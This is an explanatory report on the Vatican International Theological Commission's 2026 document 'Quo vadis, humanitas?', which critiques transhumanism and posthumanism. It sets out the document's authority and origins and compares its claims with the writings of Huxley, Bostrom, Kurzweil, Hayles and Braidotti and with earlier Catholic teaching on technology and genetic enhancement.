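# The critique of transhumanism and posthumanism in the Vatican document "Quo vadis, humanitas?"

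## Who wrote the document and what authority it has

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* (Latin for "Where are you going, humanity?") is a Catholic theological text of March 2026 by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrinal office. It is about what it means to be human when technology can alter the body and the mind. The Commission sets out a Christian account of human life and uses it to criticise transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. Posthumanism, in the Commission's strict sense, is the view that no fixed human form deserves special status and that the border between human and machine is fluid. The Commission holds that both movements look to technology for what only God can give and end up making people less human.

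The document has 164 numbered paragraphs, which this report cites by number (§). The Pillar's *'Quo vadis, humanitas?'* (2026), a reader's guide from a Catholic news site, says the document is around 28,000 words long and that its likely readers are theologians, philosophers and lay people with some theological training.

### The Commission and the rank of its texts

Pope Paul VI founded the Commission on 11 April 1969, according to the Holy See's official profile, *International Theological Commission*. The first Synod of Bishops, an assembly that advises the pope, had proposed it. The Commission helps the Holy See, and above all the doctrinal office (today the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith), examine doctrinal questions of major importance. John Paul II (1982) gave it permanent statutes in *Tredecim Anni*. Under these statutes, the pope appoints normally no more than thirty members,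 from different nations and schools of theology, for five-year terms. The cardinal who heads the doctrinal office presides, and he or the pope decides which questions the members study.

The Pillar counted 26 members of the Commission in March 2026 and compared it to an early warning system. As an example, it cited the Commission's 2018 text on "synodality", roughly the idea that the whole Church should take part in deliberating about its direction. That text came out before two sessions of the Synod of Bishops took up the subject.

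Advice of this kind is not Church teaching. Catholics use the word "magisterium" for the teaching authority of the pope and bishops, and for the teaching they give under it. In 1975 the International Theological Commission's own theologians stated in the first thesis of *The Ecclesiastical Magisterium and Theology* that the magisterium belongs to the bishops in communion with the pope, while theologians investigate and explain the faith. Omnes' *Twentieth Century Theology* quotes an earlier speech in which Paul VI told the Commission's first members that he saw no rivalry between scholarship and authority, since both serve revealed truth.

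Several other kinds of text therefore outrank *Quo vadis, humanitas?*. In a constitution of a general council, the assembled bishops teach together with the pope. In an encyclical the pope himself teaches, as Leo XIV did later in 2026 with *Magnifica Humanitas*. A declaration such as *Dignitas infinita* (2024), on human dignity, comes from the doctrinal office. Leo described that office's work in January 2026 as offering clarifications of the Church's doctrine, according to The Tablet's *Doctrine must proclaim the Gospel, Pope Leo tells DDF* (2026). A text from the Commission is the considered judgement of theologians whom the pope has chosen. Catholics have reason to take it seriously, but they are freer to disagree with it than with an encyclical.

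The Commission quotes popes and councils on almost every page, and those quotations keep the authority they had in their original documents. But the passages that matter most for the critique are mostly the theologians' own. They cite no pope or council when they define the two movements (§§14–15) or make their four main charges against them (§§57–60).

Leo XIV approved the text before it came out, but his approval looks like clearance to publish and does not make the theologians' arguments his own. Under John Paul II's statutes, a document that a majority of members have voted for may be published only if the Holy See raises no difficulty. There is a precedent from 2012, when Cardinal William Levada, the head of the doctrinal office, specifically approved the publication of the Commission's *Theology Today*. A news report on the website of PC(USA), the American Presbyterian church, noted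 that the text was nonetheless not part of official Catholic teaching. Newspapers tend to skip this distinction, as Gulf News did in its headline *AI could enable 'social control', warns Vatican*.

### How the text came about

The Commission worked on the subject from 2022 to 2025, within a single five-year term. Javier Prades López, a Spanish priest, chaired a sub-commission of nine members, one fewer than the ten ordinarily required under the statutes. They discussed the topic among themselves and with the full Commission at its plenary sessions, and the secretary general, Piero Coda, coordinated the work. The Commission voted on the document at its 2025 plenary session. Leo XIV received the members on 26 November, during that session, and encouraged them to discern the "new things" shaping the world, according to Catholic Connect's *Pope Leo XIV Calls on Theologians to Bridge Faith And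 Science* (2025).

The members' vote was unanimous and, according to the preliminary note, *in forma specifica*, which means that the Commission as a body takes responsibility for the text. Under the statutes, a text that members approve "only generically" may appear as the personal work of those who wrote it, and the Commission takes no responsibility for it. The preliminary note uses the Latin phrase for the members' vote, not for the pope's approval.

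Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who presides over the Commission as head of the doctrinal office, then obtained Leo XIV's approval and authorised publication on 9 February 2026. The preliminary note gives that date for the cardinal's authorisation, but Piro's summary for the Vatican's news service, *The International Theological Commission (ITC): Humanity's future lies in relationship, not technology*, gives it for the pope's approval. The Italian and Spanish versions came out on 4 March, and an English translation followed.

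*Quo vadis, humanitas?* marks the sixtieth anniversary of *Gaudium et spes*, the constitution on the Church in the modern world that the Second Vatican Council, an assembly of the world's Catholic bishops, issued on 7 December 1965. According to the Commission, *Gaudium et spes* was the first text of such rank to set out a systematic view of the human being in the light of Christ (§7). The Commission wanted to restate that view in response to newer ideas. Its method is "discernment", which means asking what in a body of thought is compatible with the Gospel and what is contrary to it (§6). The Commission had written on the human person before, notably in *Communion and Stewardship* (2004), and popes from Paul VI to Francis had taught at length about technology. The Commission explains that the new document adds the question of human identity itself, which its earlier documents had not explored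 explicitly and which technology now raises by allowing interventions in human nature that were unthinkable until recently (§11).

### The plan, and where the critique sits

Each of the four chapters is organised around one idea. Chapter I is about development. It covers what popes have taught on progress and how technology changes people's relationships with nature, one another, themselves and God. Chapter II is about vocation, in the broad sense that every life is a call from God to which a person responds within a family, a people and a history. In Chapter III the theologians treat identity as both a gift, since nobody makes themselves from nothing, and a task, since everyone has to shape what they have received.

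Chapter IV calls the human condition "dramatic", by which the Commission means that people become themselves through free choices in real circumstances, with the suffering and failure this involves, and that this process stays unfinished for as long as history lasts (§129). The chapter also introduces "polar tensions", pairs of opposites that run through every life: matter and spirit, man and woman, individual and community, finite and infinite. The Commission advises holding each pair together and never dropping one side to resolve the tension (§§130–138).

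| Part | Paragraphs | Leading idea | Main passages on the two movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | §§1–20 | Occasion, method, definitions | §§13–16 |
| Chapter I | §§21–62 | Development | §§22–24, 41, 49–62 |
| Chapter II | §§63–105 | Vocation | §63 |
| Chapter III | §§106–127 | Identity | §§116–118 |
| Chapter IV | §§128–158 | The dramatic condition | §128 |
| Conclusion | §§159–164 | Divinization | §161 |

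The passages in the last column make up 28 of the document's 164 paragraphs, about a sixth, with scattered remarks elsewhere (for instance, on birth in §§86–89 and on prayer in §102). Most of the rest sets out the positive proposal that life is a vocation. National Catholic Register's *International Theological Commission*, a press report from the day of publication or soon after, leads with that proposal, which is arguably a better guide to the theologians' priorities than the critique is. They describe the text as "positively orientated" towards a view of human life (§18), and they use the critique to show what they think the alternatives lack.

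### The basic terms

The Commission admits that the definitions of transhumanism and posthumanism are still fluid and that people sometimes treat the two as the same (§14). It distinguishes them by their attitude to humanity. Transhumanists, as it portrays them, keep the human being at the centre and want to perfect its present biological form, with individual immortality as the goal. Posthumanists in the strict sense doubt that there is a human form worth preserving and give up the idea that humanity is central (§15). The Commission reads transhumanism as an expression of presumption and posthumanism as one of escapism.

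The Commission sees behind both an uncritical use of the idea of human enhancement, which covers technologies for raising physical, mental or sensory abilities above what is normal or average (§55). Its examples include advanced prostheses, electronic implants, and drugs that improve performance in sport, at work or in the military. It also lists artificial fertilisation, which many people would class as a treatment for infertility rather than an enhancement. The Commission does not condemn all enhancement. It welcomes the gains that biotechnology has brought to health (§47), and it asks how far people may improve their condition while keeping the good of the human being as the aim (§55). The only rule it gives for deciding this is a balance between the technically possible and the "humanly sensible".

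The rest of the argument depends on three theological terms. Finitude is being limited, above all by death, and knowing it. Grace is God's free gift of himself, which human effort cannot produce; the Commission describes it as "first and foremost God himself", who gives himself to people in Christ and transforms them (§148). Divinization, also called deification or, in Greek, *theosis*, is the Christian teaching that through grace God gives people a share in his own life. In a long note to §24, the Commission collects statements of this teaching from early Christian writers, among them Athanasius, the fourth-century bishop of Alexandria, who taught that the Son of God became human "to make us God". In the Commission's view, people who receive this gift remain human and become fully so through it (§147). The Commission uses "self-deification" for trying to reach the same state by one's own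 power, and calls divinization the "exact opposite" of this (§161).

### The critique in brief

People know that they are finite, yet they long for more than anything finite can give them (§13). The Commission regards this wish to go beyond oneself as part of human nature and does not object to it (§23), but it does object to how transhumanism and posthumanism respond to the wish. In its view, both movements start from resentment of the human condition as it is, and of the body in particular (§57). They hold out a perfection that only some people could reach, which might divide humanity into a superior kind and an obsolete one (§§58–59). The Commission identifies this with what Pope Francis called "neo-Gnosticism", after the ancient sects that sought escape from the material world, because it treats salvation as release from body, community and history (§61). It argues that the longing can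 be fulfilled only in God, and only as a gift (§§24, 147). Those who try to produce that fulfilment by technique abandon one side of the tensions that make up a human life, and the Commission therefore calls their project for raising humanity "dehumanising" (§128).

The critique is widely shortened to three charges, that the movements promise immortality, put humanity in God's place, and rest on an illusion of limitless progress. Each has some basis in the text, but the passages are far apart and concern different things. The Commission mentions immortality when it defines transhumanism in §14, but not when it defines posthumanism in §15. The line about taking the Creator's place comes from §50, at the end of a survey of how technology affects people's relationship with God, and it concerns anyone who reduces nature and persons to "matter to be transformed". In §34 the theologians write about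 people who treat technological resources as "unlimited" and exploit the earth accordingly, and in §63 they observe that the Covid-19 pandemic weakened confidence in unlimited technological progress.

Press reports have helped to merge these statements. Mares (2026), in *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God*, applies the phrase about matter from §50 directly to the two movements. She also quotes a sentence about "bioengineering laboratories" that does not appear in the English text. Piro describes transhumanism as the wish to improve people's living conditions and posthumanism as the dream of replacing humanity. This contrast comes from §9, but there the Commission is describing two directions in current development as a whole. Its own account of transhumanism, five paragraphs later, is much less favorable.

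The fusion has some basis, since the Commission writes that trust in a world run by machines is "not far from the logic" of the two movements (§49) and that they are the strongest expression of the cultural change technology brings (§51). But the theologians attribute much of what they deplore to Western culture at large. One example is the cult of the perfect body, which they link to cosmetic surgery and drugs (§47). Most of the people concerned have probably never read a transhumanist. The difference matters when weighing objections, because whether §14 describes transhumanism accurately is a separate question from whether the complaint about the culture is justified.

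## Transhumanism and posthumanism in their own words, 1957 to 2025

In three notes to §§14–15, the International Theological Commission cites the works behind its definitions. For transhumanism, it cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, Simon Young's *Designer Evolution* and the website of Humanity+, the movement's main organisation. It also cites *Homo Deus* by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who describes transhumanist hopes without promoting them. For posthumanism, it cites the philosophers Rosi Braidotti and Francesca Ferrando, the literary theorist Cary Wolfe, and a handbook.

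The notes omit Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, and Donna Haraway and N. Katherine Hayles, whose work is the starting point for much of later posthumanism. These omissions are odd, because Huxley promised far less than his successors did, and Hayles objects to transhumanism for reasons close to some of the Commission's own.

### From Huxley to an organised movement

Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist, compared humanity in his short essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015) to someone suddenly made managing director of the business of evolution, without being asked and with no power to refuse. The job was to realise human possibilities as fully as possible. He thought that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacity, and he proposed mostly social remedies: better education, more beautiful towns, limits on population growth, and teachable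 techniques for reaching "mystical ecstasy or spiritual peace". He defined the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He hoped to end chronic disease, but he promised nothing about ageing or death and did not mention minds in machines. Yet he expected the resulting life to differ from present life as much as present life differs from that of Peking man.

Huxley held that policy should aim at "quality of people, not mere quantity". He was a leading figure in British eugenics, and later transhumanists have distanced themselves from that tradition. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) condemned the forced sterilisations of the early twentieth century and argued that parents, not the state, should make reproductive choices. He also noted that Huxley did not use "transhumanism" quite in its present sense.

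An earlier writer, the French philosopher Condorcet, came closer to the modern movement on ageing. In a book published in 1795, the year after his death, he asked whether it would be absurd to suppose that death might one day come only from accidents or from ever slower decay, so that the length of life would have no limit that anyone could specify. In 1964 the American Robert Ettinger proposed a practical stopgap, cryonics, which means storing people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

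The organised movement began with Max More, a philosopher who co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. He contributed a philosophy of life and proposed no particular technology. His group used "extropy", an informal opposite of entropy, to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* dates the first statement of transhumanism as a distinct philosophy under that name to his own 1990 essay. That essay defined transhumanism as the attempt to continue the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form" through science and technology. Many early transhumanists were libertarians. In 1998, Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded a broader body, the World Transhumanist Association, which later became Humanity+.

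### What they promise about ageing and death

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), the movement's nearest thing to a common platform, dates from the same year. The current version, which Humanity+ adopted in 2009, envisions "the possibility" of overcoming ageing but does not mention immortality. It asks that individuals have wide personal choice over life extension, cryonics and other techniques, and devotes several of its eight articles to risk, including scenarios that would destroy "most, or even all, of what we hold valuable". Natasha Vita-More, an artist and long-standing leader of the movement, more bluntly classes ageing as a disease in *The Transhumanist Manifesto* (1983, most recently revised in 2020).

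More goes further than the Declaration. His aims in *The Extropian Principles* (1998) include "an indefinite lifespan", and he challenged "the inevitability of aging and death". His later essay describes posthuman beings as free of disease, ageing and "inevitable death", which does not rule out all death, since someone who does not age can still die in an accident. More also denies that transhumanists act from terror of death. He writes that death "is nothing", merely the end of experience, and that it is undesirable because it stops people from creating, exploring and living.

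Bostrom writes that "death should be voluntary". He thinks everybody should have the right to extend their life, and he counts voluntary euthanasia as a basic human right too. He rejects "deathism", his word for philosophies that present dying of old age as a good thing, and he thinks most of their defenders would choose health and more life if offered them. He is much more cautious about whether anyone can live for ever. On the leading cosmological models of 2003, a civilisation can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy before the expansion of the universe carries the rest away, so an endless life may be physically impossible, but he adds that cosmology is still in flux and that it is too early to tell. He also quotes a saying among cryonics customers that freezing is the second worst thing that can happen to you, and warns that a cryonics contract falls far short of a guarantee.

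In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil predicts that AI applied to medicine will solve ageing within five to ten years. His central idea is "longevity escape velocity", when medical progress adds more than a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year lived. He estimates that someone diligent about health already gets back about four months per year. He expects this gain to reach a full year between 2029 and 2035 and to exceed it afterwards. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports his claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born.

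Even this is not immortality in the strict sense. By solving ageing, Kurzweil means that a person's risk of dying stops rising with age. If that risk stayed at one in a thousand every year, people would live about a thousand years on average, but only about 37 per cent would reach that age and everyone would eventually die. Kurzweil is often less careful than this definition, however. In his earlier book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that people alive after the transition would "live as long as we want".

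Kurzweil's confidence rests on the growth of computing. By his figures, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys has risen about 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, and he infers that medicine will speed up similarly once computers can simulate biology. As evidence he cites AlphaFold 2, an AI model that predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and the two days it took Moderna to find its Covid vaccine. These are real gains in finding candidate treatments, but showing that a treatment slows ageing in people takes trials, which faster chips do little to shorten. His record here is also poor. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology could rejuvenate him to a biological age of forty, which did not happen.

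Max More thinks that transhumanism doesn't depend on forecasts of this kind and commits nobody to particular methods or schedules. That description seems to fit the other authors too. The Commission describes the movement's goal as "individual immortality" (§14), which fits Kurzweil's rhetoric best. It fits More and Bostrom only if "immortality" can mean a life with no fixed limit, and it hardly fits the Declaration at all.

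### Moving a mind into a machine

Bostrom gives the fullest account of uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. First, a scan would have to be fine enough to record the connections among the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons, and the strength and stability of each connection. Researchers would also need working models of every type of neuron, so that a computer could run the whole network and reproduce the brain's behaviour. Finally, the upload would need a way to interact with the world, such as a simulated body or a robot. A slower method would replace the neurons with artificial ones, one at a time, until none of the originals remained.

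Bostrom considers whether an upload would be the same person as the original. He says it is widely accepted that a person survives if certain patterns of information persist, including memories, values and emotional dispositions, and if the person's earlier stages help to cause the later ones. An upload could meet both conditions, but so could several uploads of one brain, and they cannot all be the same person as the original. Bostrom leaves this puzzle open and adds that some transhumanists doubt uploading will ever be possible.

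The idea rests on functionalism, a theory of mind that More defends. Functionalists hold that a mental state, such as a belief or a pain, is defined by its typical causes and its effects on other mental states and behaviour. Different materials could play the same role, much as different machines can run the same program. Critics often accuse transhumanists of dualism, the belief in a soul or mind separate from matter. More replies that a mind always needs some physical form, though not necessarily a biological one. This answers the charge of dualism, but it does not settle whether a mind could leave the human body without losing something essential, which is the focus of Hayles's objection.

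Bostrom also responds to people who think of uploads as disembodied and conclude that uploading would be "the ultimate escapism", tempting only to "neurotic body-loathers". He calls this a misunderstanding, because an upload could enjoy food, drink and sex through a simulated body. The Commission also uses the word "escapism", but for posthumanism (§15), although most posthumanist writers reject uploading.

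The promises about uploading are weaker than those about ageing. Bostrom lists backup copies as a possible advantage, giving a lifespan "potentially" as long as the universe's. Publishers Weekly's review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* reports only a suggestion that people may one day transfer their memories and personality to a digital medium. The Declaration does not mention uploading.

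### What would come after the human being

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a possible future being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present people that it is no longer clearly human by present standards. Such a being might be an artificial intelligence, an enhanced uploaded mind, or a biological human after many smaller improvements. He insists that the word does not imply that humans will disappear. He presents transhumanists as wanting a world in which people may choose or decline enhancement.

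"Transhumanist Values" (2005), the first work the Commission cites, presents Bostrom's case for wanting to become posthuman. He calls human nature a "half-baked beginning" and argues that, just as a chimpanzee cannot understand what a human gets out of philosophy or music, there may be valuable ways of living that present human brains cannot grasp. To connect these with what people care about now, he uses the philosopher David Lewis's account of value. Roughly, something is valuable for a person if that person would want to want it when fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. Posthuman life could then be good by standards that people already hold, even though they cannot yet see why. The argument supports exploring such ways of living but cannot show in advance that they will be worth the risks, and Bostrom makes safety a condition of the project.

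More is readier to see humanity as something to leave behind. His *Principles* describe it as "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". Yet he denies that the aim is perfection. He coined "extropia" as an alternative to utopia, to mean a goal that recedes as people approach it, and he expects posthumans to face dangers and conflicts of their own. Kurzweil again gives dates. He predicts that tiny robots will link the brain to computers in the late 2030s, and that by 2045 people will have merged with AI and expanded their intelligence a millionfold, an event he calls the Singularity.

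Some transhumanists do talk of godlike powers, though less often than critics suggest. Bostrom writes that transhumanists discuss "godlike intelligence" and "unfading bliss", which only religions used to promise, as "hypothetical future engineering achievements". Max More prefers "technology to prayer". He complains that faith breeds passivity because it presents progress as "a gift bestowed on us by superior forces". The Commission believes nearly the opposite about gifts. Neither man treats transhumanism as strictly incompatible with religion, and a minority of transhumanists are believers.

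The Declaration and the FAQ use conditional wording throughout, leaving open whether enhancement will turn out well, and the FAQ defines transhumanism partly as the study of its own dangers. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* objects that such definitions, which More repeats, play down a faith that enhancement will do more good than harm. An inquiry that reached the opposite verdict would no longer count as transhumanist. More nearly concedes this when he writes that optimism "necessarily permeates" the movement, since nobody can think radical change desirable and also think it doomed. The Commission therefore has some ground for calling the movement's view of progress uncritical (§14), though its word "naively" is hard to reconcile with how much Bostrom has written about human extinction.

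### Why posthumanists reject the self-contained subject

Some writers use "posthuman" in a second sense, in which people can become posthuman simply by changing how they think of themselves. Bostrom calls this "a confusion or corruption" of the term. He names nobody, but Hayles, an American literary scholar, had published *How We Became Posthuman* four years earlier, in 1999. For her and the other writers in this tradition, becoming posthuman consists of this change in self-understanding. They make no forecasts about ageing or death and propose no successor species.

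They want to change a picture of the human being that they trace to European humanism. In this picture, a person is fundamentally a rational mind that owns its body and abilities, owes nothing to society for them, and is clearly separate from animals and machines. Hayles takes the part about ownership from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who found it in the writings of the early English liberals.

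Haraway, a historian of science trained in biology, argued in "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985) that three borders in this picture had broken down. Evolutionary biology and the study of animal behaviour had left no convincing gap between humans and animals. Machines that regulate and direct themselves had blurred the line between organism and machine. Microelectronics had made the line between the physical and the non-physical hard to draw. She called people in this condition cyborgs, hybrids of organism and machine. She meant the cyborg as an ironic political myth for socialist feminists, who could then stop appealing to a natural or original womanhood. The myth has no lost paradise, and the cyborg "is not made of mud and cannot dream of returning to dust".

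Braidotti adds a political charge in *The Posthuman* (2013). She argues that humanism's supposedly universal "Man", whose emblem for her is Leonardo's Vitruvian Man, was in practice European, male and able-bodied. Those who differed from this model counted as less than fully human, so she opens the book by observing that not everyone can say with certainty that they have always been human. This argument is incomplete on its own, because the remedy for a standard applied unfairly might be to apply it to everyone, as campaigners for equal rights have usually demanded.

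The posthumanists therefore also need to claim that the standard is false of everybody, including Vitruvian Man. Wolfe argues for this in *What Is Posthumanism?* (2009), drawing on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. People think in languages they did not invent and cannot fully control, and they rely on tools that shape what they can remember and perceive. Like other animals, they have vulnerable, mortal bodies, which they cannot master by reasoning. If all this goes into making a subject, then the subject has no self-contained core. Ferrando has summed up the position as a rejection of humanism, of the idea that humans are the centre and measure of everything, and of the dualisms (mind and body, human and machine) that support both.

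More complains that postmodernists like "to sneer at Enlightenment ideas", and he defends scientific reason, individual rights and progress against them. But he also thinks neuroscience has refuted the simple, unified self, and he places humans on a spectrum with other biological organisms and possible non-biological ones. He holds that a being's moral status depends on its qualities, whatever its species, and the Declaration advocates the well-being of "all sentience". The Commission therefore overstates the contrast between an "anthropocentric" transhumanism and a posthumanism that rejects anthropocentrism (§§14–15). The two movements differ more sharply over autonomy. Transhumanists want individuals to have much more control over themselves, whereas posthumanists doubt that individuals capable of such control ever existed.

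### Why they also reject transhumanism

Hayles began her book in reaction to *Mind Children* (1988), a transhumanist classic in which the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon transferring a mind from brain to computer. She found the scene a nightmare and set out to discover how anyone had come to think it possible. She traces the idea to the 1940s, when engineers defined information as a pattern that stays the same whatever carries it. The definition worked very well for telephone lines, but later writers extended it to people, as if a person were also a pattern and the body only its present carrier. Hayles replies that information always has some material form, and that human thought developed in a particular kind of body, which shapes it throughout.

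Functionalists agree that minds need a physical form, so More could accept the first half of that reply. The real disagreement is over the second half, and it is partly a factual one about how much of a person depends on having this sort of body. Nobody has uploaded a human mind, so neither side can cite a test.

Hayles instead wants a posthumanism that "recognizes and celebrates finitude as a condition of human being". A reader who didn't know the source might well attribute that line to the Commission. However, Hayles gives no theological reason for it and expects no fulfilment beyond finitude.

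Wolfe calls transhumanism an intensification of humanism, since he thinks its supporters keep the old ideal of a rational mind in command of itself and only add better technology. Braidotti also rejects the transhumanist hope of escaping the body. She takes the opposite view of death, urging her readers to make friends with its impersonal necessity because life in general goes on through other creatures. Ferrando is more sympathetic and treats the two movements as related, with a shared interest in technology, but faults transhumanists for expecting too much from technology alone. Haraway dropped the label posthumanist, preferring to write about how people live with dogs and other companion species.

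None of them opposes technology as such, and Haraway warned feminists not to demonise it. They think it has always been part of human life, and they ask whose interests a given device serves.

| | Transhumanism | Posthumanism |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Marvellous but flawed; people should be free to improve or change it. More and Bostrom think a mind could run on another physical medium. | Essential to thought and bound up with other bodies and tools. Hayles, Wolfe and Braidotti reject escape from it. |
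| Death | An evil to postpone, and to make voluntary if possible. Kurzweil gives dates; Bostrom leaves open whether anyone can live for ever. | A condition of life. Hayles and Braidotti urge people to accept it. |
| Human uniqueness | Humans have unusual abilities, but moral status does not depend on species. Present humanity is an early stage. | No sharp border separates humans from animals or machines. "Man" was never a neutral standard. |
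| Technology | The chief means by which individuals can extend their powers, with serious risks. | Part of human life from the start, and always political. It offers no release from dependence. |

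## Catholic teaching on technology and remaking the human being, 1965 to 2025

In *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), published eight years after Huxley's essay, the bishops at the Second Vatican Council also started from the growth of human power. They observed that people now provide for themselves many benefits they once expected from "heavenly powers" (§33). They wrote that Christians do not regard human achievements as a challenge to God, and believe that "the triumphs of the human race are a sign of God's grace" (§34).

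The bishops worried about the purpose of human activity, asking, "What is the meaning and value of this feverish activity?" (§33). They answered that it should serve the real good of humanity and allow people to fulfil their whole vocation (§35). Technical advances, they said, supply the material for human progress but cannot bring it about on their own. They also admitted that the Church does not always have a solution to particular problems.

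The council had already described people as limited in many ways yet "boundless" in their desires (§10), and the 2026 critique begins from this longing. The bishops thought it a mistake to expect "a genuine and total emancipation of humanity wrought solely by human effort". They named nobody, but probably had Marxism in mind more than anything resembling transhumanism. They discussed technology that changes the earth and society and, in war, threatens the survival of the species. Their chapter on human activity does not consider changing the human organism.

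### Paul VI and John Paul II on the test of progress

In *Populorum Progressio*, an encyclical on the development of poor countries, Paul VI (1967) turned the council's question into a criterion. He wrote that authentic development must foster "the development of each man and of the whole man" (§14), which Catholics call integral development. "Each" means that progress for a few is not enough, and "whole" means that people need moral, social and spiritual growth as well as income. The Commission later applied the same test to enhancement when it objected that transhumanism and posthumanism exalt some dimensions of the human being at the expense of others (§62 of the 2026 document).

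Paul VI also warned that "technocracy", the reign of technology, could do as much harm in future as economic liberalism had done in the past (§34). The Commission quotes this paragraph in its survey of earlier teaching but omits the sentence about technocracy, and then presents the idea as Francis's. Francis developed the idea much further, but he did so 48 years after Paul VI's warning.

"Man becomes truly man only by passing beyond himself," Paul VI wrote (§42). This is close to Huxley's "man remaining man, but transcending himself", but the two disagreed about how people transcend themselves. For Paul VI, human life reaches its highest perfection through union with Christ (§16), and a humanism closed to God eventually turns against human beings. This argument already contains much of the Commission's case. Paul VI still accepted self-making, provided that people act according to the nature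 God gave them, and he called each person the "chief architect" of their own success or failure (§15). In 1967 few people had practical reasons to ask whether human nature could itself be redesigned.

*Redemptor hominis*, John Paul II's 1979 encyclical, took a darker tone. He described people as living in fear of what they make, because the best work of human genius could become the means of "unimaginable self-destruction" (§15). He asked whether progress makes human life "more human" and answered that in various respects it plainly does. But he also asked whether people themselves were becoming better, meaning more spiritually mature, more responsible, and readier to help the weakest. From this he drew "the priority of ethics over technology" and a preference for "being more" over "having more" (§16).

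John Paul II thus shifted attention from what technology does for people to what kind of people it makes them. By his standard, a longer life or a better memory would not count as progress unless the people who gained them also became better. His contrast between being and having distinguishes him less clearly from the transhumanists, though. Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman could allow richer ways of living, and could easily adopt "being more" as a slogan. To exclude Bostrom's project, the Church needed to explain which kinds of "more" are good for a human being.

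### The first rulings on altering human nature

In response to developments in genetics, *Communion and Stewardship* (2004) asked "how far is man allowed to remake himself?" (§81). Earlier members of the Commission wrote this study of the belief that God made people in his own image, and Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, who became Pope Benedict XVI the next year, gave permission to publish it.

The theologians argued that nobody has a full right to dispose of their own body. Such a right lets someone choose a thing's purpose, replace its parts or destroy it. People can have it over a tool, which is valuable only for its uses, but the body is part of the person, who is good in himself or herself (§§82–84). Surgeons may still amputate a limb or remove an organ. Under what Catholic moralists call the principle of totality and integrity, they may sacrifice a lower function for the better functioning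 of the whole person, but a fundamental human faculty only to save life (§83). Transhumanists assume that individuals have a much wider right over their own bodies. The posthumanist Hayles would side with the theologians against this view, since she also rejects the picture of a mind that owns its body.

The theologians were less restrictive about genetic changes than their starting point might suggest. They did not consider a change wrong simply because later generations would inherit it. Germ-line therapy corrects a defect in sperm, eggs or embryos so that descendants inherit the correction. They judged that this "would in itself be acceptable" if it did not involve disproportionate risks, the loss of many embryos or artificial reproduction (§90). To avoid these problems, they proposed repairing the stem cells that produce a man's sperm so that he could father healthy children in the ordinary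 way.

Genetic enhancement was another matter (§91). The theologians considered the argument that people are "co-creators" with God and may therefore manage human evolution, the job that Huxley thought humanity already had. They rejected it because it assumes the full right of disposal that they had just denied. They gave further reasons:

- Producing a being that is less than human would be "radically immoral".
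- A superhuman with essentially new spiritual faculties is "unthinkable", because the human soul is not made by human hands and genetic engineering cannot reach it.
- Each person's biological uniqueness belongs to that person, and nobody may use it as a mere means to better traits.
- Later generations would have to live with bodies that others had designed, without having had any say.

The argument about the superhuman is weaker than it sounds. If nobody can engineer a soul, there is no reason to fear that someone will, and the argument doesn't apply to the longer lives and sharper memories that transhumanists propose. The appeal to the freedom of later generations has a different problem. Nobody chooses their genes, and a cure for an inherited disease also settles a child's traits without consent. The theologians replied that a cure is different because it releases something already there.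 They wrote that gene therapy for Down's syndrome would change a person's appearance and mental gifts, but would help to express a "real identity which is blocked by a defective gene". Many families would probably deny that the syndrome hides who their child is. An adult who takes a drug or accepts an implant imposes nothing on a future person, so the theologians' only objection in that case was the argument about disposing of one's body.

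The Vatican's doctrinal office, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, took up the subject in *Dignitas Personae* (2008), an instruction on bioethics. The official summary, *Regarding the Instruction Dignitas Personae* (2008), explains that new techniques had raised questions that the office's earlier instruction, *Donum vitae* (1987), had not treated directly. *Dignitas Personae* has much more authority than anything the Commission publishes. In its conclusion, the office asks Catholics to receive the instruction's contents with "religious assent" (§37).

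The office accepted gene therapy on ordinary body cells in principle, if the patient consents and the risks are proportionate to the disease (§26). It ruled out germ-line therapy "in its current state", because it could harm offspring and because treating an embryo requires in vitro fertilisation. It then discussed genetic engineering for non-medical purposes (§27), making most of the arguments the Commission would make eighteen years later.

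The office wrote that some proposals of this kind show dissatisfaction with or even "rejection of the value of the human being as a finite creature". They would encourage a eugenic mentality by favouring qualities that a particular culture admires and stigmatising people who lack them. Any decision about which changes count as improvements, or how far to satisfy individual requests, would be arbitrary, so some people would end up imposing their will on others. It also wrote that the attempt to create a new type of human being contains an ideological element in which "man tries to take the place of his Creator".

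The point about stigma answers Bostrom's defence that parents, not the state, would make the choices, because if most parents chose the same admired traits, children without them could suffer even though no official had coerced anyone. But the claim that every standard of improvement is arbitrary goes too far. A good memory is useful in almost any kind of life, even if the value of height and looks depends heavily on fashion.

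The office wrote that through technical work people share in God's creative power and act as stewards of creation (§36). It described only the deliberate making of a new human type, not technology in general, as taking the Creator's place.

### Benedict XVI, Francis and the way people see the world

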